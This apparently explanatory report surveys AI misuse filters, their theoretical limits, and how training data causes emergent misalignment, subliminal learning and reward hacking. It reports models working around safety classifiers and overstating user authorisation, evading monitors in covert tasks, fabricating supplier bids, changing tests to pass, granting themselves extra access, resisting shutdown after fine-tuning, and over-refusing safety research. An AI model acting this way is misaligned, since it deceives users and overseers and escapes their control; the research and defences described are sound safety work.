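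*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method in which Claude reviews its own conversations. After each response, a short added instruction has Claude state whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures don't measure how many harmful conversations both systems missed. Since June 2026, the method has exposed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found.

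Review also lets a provider act against a person instead of a single message. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a customer repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the high-risk requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the customer loses access to the model.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that companies send a scrambled identifier for the user with each request, so that OpenAI can tell users apart without learning their names. If one pupil out of thousands at a tutoring company causes trouble, OpenAI can then block that pupil without cutting off the whole company. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier, so a pupil blocked by mistake could stay blocked.

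Human investigators handle the most serious cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including systems for monitoring dissidents and a network of fake dating apps. Only one of these cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or another model in its class. Fable's stricter filters may be one reason, but Fable was also on sale for only part of that period.

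All of this requires someone to keep records of the conversations, but some customers' contracts forbid the provider from keeping them. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that looks for misuse across many requests while the records stay in the customer's own cloud.

### The filter doesn't know who is asking

If a pupil pastes in an exam question, the tutoring model's filter can't detect whether it comes from last year's paper or from an exam the pupil is currently taking, because the wording and the correct answer are the same in both cases.

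Legitimate cybersecurity work often looks like an attack. Companies pay specialists to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, and the specialists use the same techniques as criminals. Anthropic says the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", but a filter can't check a user's claim to have permission. Biology has the same problem. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom.

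A better classifier would not solve this, because the missing information isn't in the text. The developer can only choose between blocking more harmless requests and allowing more harmful ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic set a wide "safety margin", so the filter blocks many requests that are probably harmless. The alternative is to get the missing information by checking users' identity and employer, then give approved users a less restricted model. GovAI lists this kind of access control and monitoring as the two safeguards that apply once a model is in use.

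### Harmless answers can add up

Suppose the tutoring company has a rule against writing pupils' essays for them. Over a week, a pupil asks the model for an outline on the causes of the First World War, then for an example of a good opening paragraph, and then for help with the wording of each point. Each answer is ordinary teaching, but together they amount to the model writing the essay.

This also happens with dangerous tasks. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known cyberattacks. Fable alone never produced a complete working attack, but in four sessions testers obtained one by combining individually permitted answers with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic says the second model supplied the critical steps and expects that less capable models could have done as well on their own, so it's unclear how much Fable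 contributed.

Judging whole conversations instead of single messages helps, and so does reviewing an account's activity over weeks. Neither helps much against someone who splits the work across several accounts or several companies' models, because each provider then sees only some of the pieces.

### Lies and sabotage can look ordinary

Suppose the tutoring company asks the model for a small program to average its pupils' marks, and the program leaves out the last pupil on every list. A filter for weapons, abuse or hacking would find nothing to flag in it, and no filter can tell whether the fault was deliberate. The company could find the fault by running the program on a list whose average it already knew.

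Dishonest advice is similarly hard to spot. *GAVEL* (2026) tested detectors on conversations in which a model mixed self-promotion into medical advice. GPT-4 detected 24% of them from the text. GAVEL's own detector, which reads activations, detected 73% by looking for signs that the model was trying to build trust while discussing healthcare. Good doctors also do this, so a rule like this could easily raise false alarms.

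The problem grows when models act on computers and can interfere with the checks. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, caught the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, and the model seemed to be trying to finish its assigned task. In LinuxArena, a test of whether a model can carry out a covert task without a monitoring model noticing, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 13.9% of attempts when it could reason before acting and 22% when it could not. A monitor that catches most such attempts is useful, but these success rates would be alarming in a model that often made them.

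### Why no outside filter can be perfect

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that filters must have gaps, however well they are engineered. They consider what they call semantic censorship, which means blocking text for its meaning rather than its particular words.

Part of their case rests on a classic result about computer programs, which language models can write. A perfect checker would be able to determine whether any program will ever delete a file. If a program P deletes nothing, we can write a new program that runs P and then deletes a file. The new program deletes the file only if P finishes, so the checker could also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

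The proof assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory, and that the checker must be right about all of them. Real filters can take the easier option of blocking any program they can't classify. This will also block some harmless programs, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a filter can't judge text whose meaning it can't recover. This assumes that the model and the user can understand something that the filter can't. The assumption is strongest for a filter that sees only the answer, and weaker for an exchange classifier, which also reads the conversation. Their remaining argument, about harmless pieces, assumes that the harmful task can be divided into parts that the rules allow. They conclude that developers should treat moderation as a computer security problem, expecting attacks and using several defences, instead of hoping for a perfect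 classifier.

A filter normally uses much less computing power than the model it guards. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that there can be models for which some harmful prompts look just like harmless ones to any filter with too little computing power, even though the model itself can interpret them. They also describe a setting in which filtering the answers would take too much computation. The proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions that certain problems can't be solved with less than a certain amount of computation. Most cryptographers believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

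The result concerns external filters that use much less computation than the model. A probe uses very little computation, but it draws on the results of the model's own computation, so the proof doesn't straightforwardly apply to it. Self-assessment uses the full model. Neither method is guaranteed to work, because a probe may miss the relevant signal and a dishonest model might assess itself dishonestly.

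More importantly, these proofs show that some attack exists, but not how many people will find it, how long that will take, or how useful the answers will be. Cunningham and colleagues found that two workarounds for the older filters reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

A filter that blocks only some harmful answers also gives more protection when a harmful project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. In a ten-step project, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which overstates the protection, because a technique that works on one question will often work on the next.

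## Why can a harmless-looking dataset do harm?

Output filters miss harm that no single answer reveals, and most screening of training data has the same limitation because a classifier or a person judges each example alone. Training fits one set of weights to all the examples together, starting from what the model has already learned. The result therefore depends on both the whole dataset and the original model, and this screening examines neither.

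### Too much chess

Suppose the tutoring company's staff like chess. One explains probability with a chess tournament, and another compares a peace treaty to an exchange of knights. If 50 of the 5,000 support chats contain chess references like these, the fine-tuned model will probably behave much as before, but if 4,000 do, it may start bringing up chess when a pupil asks about photosynthesis.

Each chat in both files is fine on its own. An item-by-item screen checks each chat without considering the rest of the file, so if it passes the chess chats in the first file, it has to pass similar ones in the second. It could block the second file only by rejecting all chess chats, which would be absurd. A more accurate classifier would have the same problem.

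As with the steering by surname, a count across the whole file could expose the pattern. The effect also depends on the starting model, since a model that already talked about chess all the time would hardly change.

Harmful traits can depend on the rest of the dataset in the same way as minor ones, such as an unwanted fondness for chess. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and make a model misaligned in another, so auditing part of the data in isolation can mislead.

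### Losing refusals by accident

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but later training on ordinary data can weaken those refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular public collections of everyday instructions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly. Before and after this training, they sent the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies prohibited, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Both models gave more harmful answers after the ordinary training, though training on openly harmful examples did more damage.

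The formula for fine-tuning makes this less surprising. Training searches for the change in the weights, Δθ, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is the user's message in example i, sᵢ is the developer's standing instructions, aᵢ is the answer in the file, θ is the original weights, and p is the probability that the model would produce that answer. An example adds 0.69 to the sum when p is 0.5, but only 0.11 when p is 0.9. Training therefore makes the answers in the file more likely.

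If the file contains no requests that the model should refuse, the training loss doesn't measure refusals, so training can weaken them without increasing the loss. Screening can't detect this problem by flagging individual examples, because the problem comes from examples missing from the file.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why the refusals weaken. The model may forget some of its earlier training, or training it to be as helpful as possible may work against its tendency to refuse. They give the example of someone who builds a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original safety training and takes no further precautions. The tutoring company could easily make the same mistake.

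Later evidence is mixed. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study of fine-tuning for well-defined tasks, which found that well-meaning users were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. Sorting pupils' messages into "maths", "history" and "other" would be such a task. The model learns to choose from a few possible answers rather than to comply with every sort of instruction.

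Zhang, Zhou and colleagues then challenged that finding. They fine-tuned three small open-weight models on seven tasks, using two learning rates, one ten times the other. (The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights.) The higher rate weakened safety substantially more in all three models and on most of the tasks, but it also generally improved their performance on the task, so a user would have a good reason to choose it. The starting model mattered too. Mistral-7B, which complied with 65.5% of the harmful prompts in one test before fine-tuning, got considerably worse even at the lower rate. The other two models started at 12.75% and 9.5%.

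Both findings could be right. The 2024 result is reassuring for a hosted service whose provider starts with a well-protected model and controls the learning rate, as OpenAI did in 2023. It is less reassuring for someone who downloads an open-weight model and tunes it for the best score.

One remedy is to add examples of good refusals to the file. When randomly chosen safety examples made up 1% of the data, Llama 3 still complied with an average of 59.23% of harmful prompts after training on the seven tasks. The figure fell to 13.70% when Zhang, Zhou and colleagues instead chose examples that addressed the model's weaknesses. A refusal that the model already gives reliably teaches it little, so the value of even a good example depends on the model.

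### Bad code and bad character

In emergent misalignment, a model acquires faults that seem unrelated to its training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and extended it to eight more fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated questions in each field, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each question. They then tested the fine-tuned models with 44 unrelated prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.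 For example, a misaligned model asked how to make a quick buck might suggest selling counterfeit goods, while a normal one suggests mowing lawns.

The researchers also mixed wrong answers with correct ones, keeping each file at 6,000 examples. The table shows how often the resulting models gave misaligned answers.

| Share of wrong answers in the file | Insecure code | Subtly wrong health advice |
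|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 0.0% | 18.2% |
| 75% | 0.7% | 30.5% |
| 100% | 17.7% | 61.5% |

Unlike the chess chats, the examples here are individually faulty. A doctor could reject the bad answers in the health file one by one, but a filter for violence, hate and self-harm would probably miss most of them because they contain nothing offensive. Training on subtly wrong advice also produced, on average, slightly more misalignment than training on almost comically wrong advice. Wang and colleagues warn that incorrect but innocuous-looking data may get past safeguards designed to find malicious data.

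In the table, a few wrong answers among many good ones had almost no effect, which is somewhat reassuring about accidental errors. But the researchers caution that much smaller shares of bad data have changed models' behaviour in other experiments.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without any bad answers in the starting data. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini on ordinary questions, using an automatic grader that rewarded wrong answers, and the model became misaligned. Someone who screened only the questions would have found nothing, because the fault was in the grading.

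### Does the model learn a character?

Wang and colleagues explain the effect in terms of personas. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writers and characters, including nasty ones. Training on bad advice strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, including the model's representation of a malicious or sarcastic character. This makes the model more likely to imitate that character's many other bad behaviors too.

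The share of wrong answers might matter so much because of what it suggests about who wrote them. A reader might be trying to guess whether a set of answers came from a malicious adviser, who is wrong half the time, or a careful one, who is wrong 1% of the time. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds of malice by 50, and each correct answer roughly halves them. After ten answers, the odds of malice are about nine times lower than at the start if one was wrong, and about a thousand times higher if three were. Training could respond to the balance of evidence in a similar way, though it doesn't literally perform this calculation.

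The researchers looked for such personas with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature directly and saw the behaviour change. The written reasoning of some of the reasoning models also included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona.

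Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject this account and argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation, in which a model misbehaves most on prompts that resemble its training data. For 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data in the original model's internal activity, then fine-tuned the model and rated how evil its answers were. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil rating (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The researchers found no such pattern when they instead told a model to play an evil character.

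Researchers rewrote datasets in a different format while keeping the content, for example by turning medical advice into short computer programs. This roughly halved the misalignment on average. The same wrong facts can therefore do different amounts of damage depending on their format.

The correlation doesn't rule out personas, since a model might learn a character that comes out more strongly in familiar settings. Li and colleagues also extracted a "misalignment direction" from the activity of a model trained on insecure code, and removed it from a copy of the same base model trained on bad medical advice. The medical model became more misaligned, which is harder to explain than the correlation if all misaligned models share a single evil persona. But they used different models from OpenAI's and a different way of finding the direction, so they did not test the toxic persona feature itself.

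There is also some doubt about how easily the damage can be undone. Wang and colleagues took the model that gave 17.7% misaligned answers and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which reduced the figure to 0.1%. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, the results looked even more encouraging. The safe advice repaired the model within 40 examples, and the model stayed well behaved through the second round of risky advice.

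Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They used only one base model and a test of eight questions, so this doesn't settle much about GPT-4o. Because they did reproduce emergent misalignment, their results cast more doubt on the quick cure than on the problem itself.

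### Owls in the numbers

Subliminal learning is the hardest case for a screen, because a model can pick up a trait from examples that contain nothing wrong and nothing related to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who discovered it in 2025, instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the lists, without the instruction, and the student came to prefer owls too.

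*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that harmful traits can transfer as well as harmless ones like a love of owls. The harmful traits included a hidden backdoor and a tendency to hack in tasks where the model acts on a computer. It also found that the effect is sensitive to the exact setup. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), all eight new kinds of training task passed on animal preferences, but results varied by animal. When the task was summarising text, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, while a preference for giraffes never did.

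Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how a list of numbers can carry a preference. They recorded a model's internal activity with an instruction such as "You love cats" and again with a neutral instruction, and averaged the difference over many prompts:

v = average of (activity with the cat instruction − activity with the neutral instruction)

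The result, v, is a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes the model's behaviour when added to the model's activity. Adding v to a model without the cat instruction made it write number lists that passed on the preference. Removing v from a teacher with the instruction almost eliminated the transfer.

Adding v slightly changes everything the model writes, including the numbers. A student with the same starting weights can learn to reproduce those numbers by developing a similar vector, which in that model also means liking cats. In a different model, the same numbers correspond to some other internal change, or to nothing in particular. The teacher and the student therefore usually need to start from the same weights for the preference to transfer.

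The signal is also fragile. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), it depends on a few rare positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys it. Blank and colleagues could produce subliminal learning only with low-rank training, a common and efficient method that trains a small addition to the weights instead of all of them. In their main model, the animals that never transferred were those for which adding the steering vector also had no effect.

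### What the theorem proves

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about subliminal learning. A model with only two weights shows the main idea.

Suppose the teacher and the student start identical, and a small training step changes the teacher's two weights by d = (1, 2), in some tiny unit. For one input, let g = (3, −1) be the rate at which the model's output changes with each weight. The teacher's output then changes by g · d = 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1.

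To copy the new output, the student adjusts its weights in the direction (g · d) g, which here is (3, −1). The teacher's change was (1, 2), so the student's second weight moves the opposite way. But the overall agreement between the two changes is (3, −1) · (1, 2) = 3 − 2 = 1, which is positive. In general the agreement equals (g · d)², which can't be negative. So whatever the input is, the student's first small step can't move it against the teacher's change overall. If the teacher's step increased its preference for owls, the student's step will normally increase the student's preference for them a little too.

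Now suppose the student starts with different weights, and its output responds to them according to g′ = (−3, 1). Even if both models gave the same output at the start, the agreement would be (g · d)(g′ · d) = 1 × (−1) = −1, and copying the teacher would move the student away from the trait. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the agreement becomes the square (g · d)² only when the two models share a starting point.

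The theorem covers only one small step from that shared point, but real training takes thousands of steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't guarantee that later steps will go in the same direction as the teacher's change, especially once the teacher has moved far from the shared point.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many training steps. They trained a small teacher network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs that had nothing to do with digits. A student network with the same starting weights was trained only to copy those three outputs on images of random noise. Across 100 runs, the student recognised an average of 55% of digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

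About 78% of the student's steps moved it slightly towards recognising digits. When the researchers removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the three outputs just as well as before. This strongly suggests that the small movements add up over training, at least in a small network. Using this removal as a defence requires the developer to know which trait to remove. A milder defence that didn't require this knowledge left the student at 49% accuracy.

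Finding out which model wrote the data may help a developer more than reading it closely. The tutoring company's chats carry little risk of this kind because they came from human staff. The risk would be greater if the company used a copy of its own base model, under some unusual instruction, to write thousands of extra practice dialogues. Testing for the exact trait after training may also miss part of the effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's favourite colour can make a student more likely to favour related colours too.

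### Business lessons for Claude Opus 4.7

Most of these experiments use artificial data, but Anthropic has described a similar problem in a commercial model. It trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in withstanding hostile AI agents, both of which sound sensible. In the system card for the next model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, so it removed the training from that model.

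For example, a simulated trader might get a better price by exaggerating a rival's offer, and any one exaggeration would look like ordinary haggling. Anthropic's account doesn't give this much detail, so some of the training episodes may have contained plain lies that a reader would have caught. The company does use software to review its training transcripts. For Opus 4.8, it sampled several hundred thousand and found that in about 0.1% of episodes the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task.

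Removing the business training made the model worse at running a simulated business. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. At the lower "High" setting, they finished with $7,971 and $5,787. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 fell for scammers more often and negotiated worse deals. It was also more honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still formed price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and that testers found none of the deception seen in earlier models.

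Opus 4.8 was also more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 in some tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in something the model reads while it works, such as an email or web page. Anthropic defends against these attacks with extra safeguards during use, including probes. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded when the models could reason before acting.

| Test | Opus 4.7 alone | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.7 with safeguards | Opus 4.8 with safeguards |
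|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.34% | 7.03% | 0.43% | 2.09% |
| Using a computer's screen and mouse | 0.46% | 7.14% | 0.61% | 5.11% |
| Web browsing | 40.0% | 31.5% | 4.2% | 0.5% |

In coding, the safeguards brought Opus 4.8 back to roughly where Opus 4.7 had been without them. In computer use, they recovered only a small part of the loss. Opus 4.8 did better in web browsing, but the testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which put the older model at a disadvantage. Anthropic's summary that its safeguards close the gap in practice is therefore too generous for two of the three tests.

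Anthropic blames the missing training for the poor business results, but it doesn't say that the same change caused the weakness to prompt injection. It could have, since the training was partly about resisting hostile agents, but the two models may differ in many other ways. The safeguards also address a different problem from the scams, because a supplier who asks twice the normal price hasn't hidden any instructions for a probe to detect.

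Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business skills without the dishonesty. Later results suggest that this is difficult. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Claude Fable 5, tested in June, a step back towards the earlier models' behaviour. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in August Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while setting a record in a competitive version of the simulation, with an average final balance of $11,182.

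## Can a reader predict what a model will learn from a dataset?

Anthropic left the business training out of Claude Opus 4.8 because it had seen the effects in Opus 4.7. Predicting those effects from the training data would have taken fewer resources, whether a person or an AI system read the data. How well that works depends a lot on whether the reader knows what kind of problem to look for.

### Problems that researchers already know

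During reinforcement learning, a model can learn reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program might change the test so that the broken program passes. Anthropic runs an automatic monitor over its models' attempts during this training and uses the same tools to filter example answers for fine-tuning.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of a key part of this monitor on data the company knew was bad. The monitor reliably caught all the emergent misalignment datasets, which came from published papers. It also caught about 90% of the reward hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue in real training.

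The monitor missed four kinds of hack. In the first, the model tried to use a tool in an unsupported way, which the monitor classified as inefficiency. In the second, the model did only the part of the task that would be graded, or found easy points. In the third, it stated a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it. The monitor missed the fourth kind because the training instructions described the hack as permissible. Developers sometimes add such instructions, called inoculation prompts, to keep a bad habit from spreading beyond the task where the model learned it. The monitor also caught fewer hacks when a model repeatedly rewrote them to evade it.

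This is good evidence that a monitor can recognise familiar problems, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise unfamiliar ones. Anthropic also gives no false positive rate. Anyone who has heard of emergent misalignment will be suspicious of a file full of insecure code, but few people would have expected training on it to make a model give malicious advice before researchers tried it.

Anthropic doesn't expect to find every problem this way. Some bad behaviour comes from pretraining, and some comes from unbalanced data in which each example looks harmless. One model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced this to an imbalance between datasets meant to teach safe behaviour, which had led the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features.

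Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes worked around obstacles in worrying ways, such as by giving themselves more access to a computer system. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged loosely similar reward hacking during training, but the company couldn't predict what the model would learn from it or how that would carry over to real use. Anthropic says it didn't know how risky the model was when it first deployed it internally.

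### Guessing the effects of 64 datasets

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to collect 6,575. Each contains about 150 questions and answers. Training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on any one of them made it more likely to show one of eight behaviours. The behaviours include resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving, acting like someone from the nineteenth century, and steering people towards academic careers.

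One dataset has sensible answers to questions about how to thicken a beef stew, how to fix a printer and who designed the Hagia Sophia. After training on it, the model showed some sign of encouraging self-harm in its answers to 5 of 80 test prompts. The effects are often this modest. But 72% of the datasets had the intended effect on all five other models tested, so the effects are not specific to one model and it makes sense to look for them in the data.

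The researchers then asked 25 people who work in machine learning to predict the effects of 64 of these datasets, and excluded four who failed an attention check. For each dataset, participants saw ten examples, could open all 150, and chose one of the eight behaviours, typically in under three minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, did the same task.

| What counts as correct | Guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
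|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight behaviours that the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour that the search had aimed for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

Guessing scores 50% in the first row because most of the datasets caused several behaviours at once. The researchers probably did a little better than chance under either rule, though the 95% intervals for their lead are about 14 points wide.

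The 86% is less impressive than it looks, because one behaviour was so common. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 43 of the 64 datasets caused. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading the datasets, would have scored at least 67%, more than the human experts. Ye and colleagues think the behaviour is so common because fine-tuning makes the small model engage with questions about shutdown that it would otherwise answer with a disclaimer.

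The choice of datasets also affects the scores. The search favoured data that AI judges considered ordinary and harmless, so these datasets should be harder to read than typical training data. Before the human study, three AI models had also tried to identify the intended behaviour of every dataset in the collection. For each behaviour, the researchers picked two datasets that none of the three models got right, two that one got right, two that two got right, and two that all three got right. On the chosen datasets, the three models' average score therefore had to be

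(0 + 1 + 2 + 3) / (4 × 3) = 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of those three models, and the researchers ran it again at a higher effort setting. Its 57% therefore mostly reflects how they chose the datasets. If they had used only datasets that all three models missed, the models' original answers would have scored zero. People also found those datasets harder, scoring 5 points above chance on them, compared with 24 points above chance on the datasets that all three models got right.

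GPT-5.6 Sol clearly beat the people on the same 64 datasets, which is a reason to use AI readers. But bigger models weren't consistently better, and some effects may be impossible to predict from the data because they depend on chance in the training run. In a follow-up collection with a stricter rule for what counts as an effect, the researchers retrained the model on 540 datasets, and only 66% produced the intended behaviour again.

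### Forecasting whether anything will go wrong

The participants in that study knew that each dataset caused at least one of eight behaviours, but a developer usually has to ask whether a dataset will do any harm. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turned this question into a prediction task. The forecaster gets a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy, and estimates the probability that training on the data will make the failure noticeably more common.

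The researchers created more than 5,000 of these questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure. To find the answers, they trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure, with one bad option per question. They counted a failure only if the increase in bad answers was statistically significant and larger than harmless training normally causes. For the final test, they held back the five most capable models and some of the datasets, because a developer will want forecasts about new models and new data.

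Frontier models predicted poorly when the researchers simply showed them 100 training examples and asked for a probability. Their AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Models forecasting their own behaviour scored 0.448, so they seem to have no special insight into how training will change them.

Chen and colleagues got better forecasts by splitting the problem into four signals:

- α is how often this failure appeared in earlier training runs.
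- γ is how coherently the data pushes a model towards this failure. An AI auditor searches the dataset and writes a report, and a model then scores it.
- B is the highest γ score for any of the failures, which indicates how strongly the data encourages misbehaviour in general.
- b is how often the model already picks the bad answers before training.

A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then combines them:

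p = σ(w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b)

Here p is the forecast, the w's are weights learned from earlier training runs, and σ is the same squeezing function that probes use. If the sum in the brackets is 0, the forecast is 50%, and if it is −1.3, the forecast is about 21%. In practice the forecast depends almost entirely on B, which fits with emergent misalignment. For example, a file of flattering business advice might contain no deception, but its strong push towards flattery would still raise the forecast for deception.

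The combined method reached an AUROC of 0.801. On a test set split equally between cases where the failure appeared and cases where it didn't, it classified 69.7% correctly. The method is useful for deciding which datasets to examine more closely, but it is wrong about three times in ten, which is too often for a developer to rely on it alone.

The researchers also gave the four signals to GPT-5.6 Sol and let it make its own forecast. Its AUROC was 0.785, almost as good as the regression's, so most of the improvement in ranking came from the signals. Its probabilities were much less accurate, though. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 or 0), was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the regression (lower is better). About 22% of the test cases went wrong, so forecasting 22% every time would have scored about 0.17, which is better than GPT-5.6 Sol's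 score.

These forecasts cover only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and the researchers wrote many of the datasets to contain a particular failure. The method also requires someone to list the failures to check for. It might reveal that the tutoring company's chats encourage flattery, but it wouldn't cover chess unless chess were on the list.

### Removing the examples that a forecast flags

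A forecast would be more useful if it also helped a developer repair the dataset. Chen and colleagues gave a classifier the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and had it remove the examples it judged responsible. They tested this on 1,000 conversations from the public dataset UltraChat, all of which had already passed content moderation.

On the multiple-choice questions, this filtering led to the least added misalignment in all four models the researchers trained, although it tied with an ordinary classifier on one of them. Randomly discarding half the data was the worst option for three of the four. Results were mixed when the researchers compared their filter with deleting the same number of examples at random, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from choosing the right examples.

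The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds long, open-ended conversations with a model. Misalignment increased by 0.09 with their filter, 0.12 with the ordinary classifier and 0.13 with no filtering. The error bars for their filter and for no filtering overlapped, so it is unclear whether the filter helped in conversations. One possible reason for the weak result is that the forecast is about the whole dataset, while the filter has to judge single examples. Another is that the researchers trained the forecaster to predict multiple-choice answers, which may not match how a model behaves in conversation.

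### Tracing behaviour back to examples

Training-data attribution starts with a behaviour and looks for the training examples that caused it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, distinguishes two approaches, the simpler of which searches for text that the model has copied. This doesn't help with a model that learned dishonesty from haggling, because its dishonest answers may not repeat anything in the data.

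The other approach uses gradients, which show how training on an example would change each of the model's weights. Suppose a model has only two weights, and changing them in the direction (2, 1) makes a certain bad answer more likely. Training on one example changes the weights by (3, −1), and training on another changes them by (−1, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding gives 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 for the first example and −2 + 1 = −1 for the second. The first example therefore makes the bad answer more likely, and the second makes it slightly less likely, whatever their text looks like.

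A more exact version, called an influence function, estimates the effect of giving example m a little more weight in training:

influence of example m = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇ℓₘ

Here φ measures the bad behaviour, ℓₘ is the model's error on the example, and ∇ means the gradient. H describes how the error curves as the weights change, so it corrects for some weights being easier to move than others. Calculating H for a large model takes a lot of computation, and many methods approximate it or leave it out.

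*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) examined only the last four blocks of layers in two models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers collected the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, then checked whether the insecure examples pushed the models towards those answers more than similar examples of secure code did. The link was strong for one model (AUROC 0.865) and weak for the other (0.604). Because the comparison requires harmful answers from a misaligned model, a developer can make it only after a model has gone wrong.

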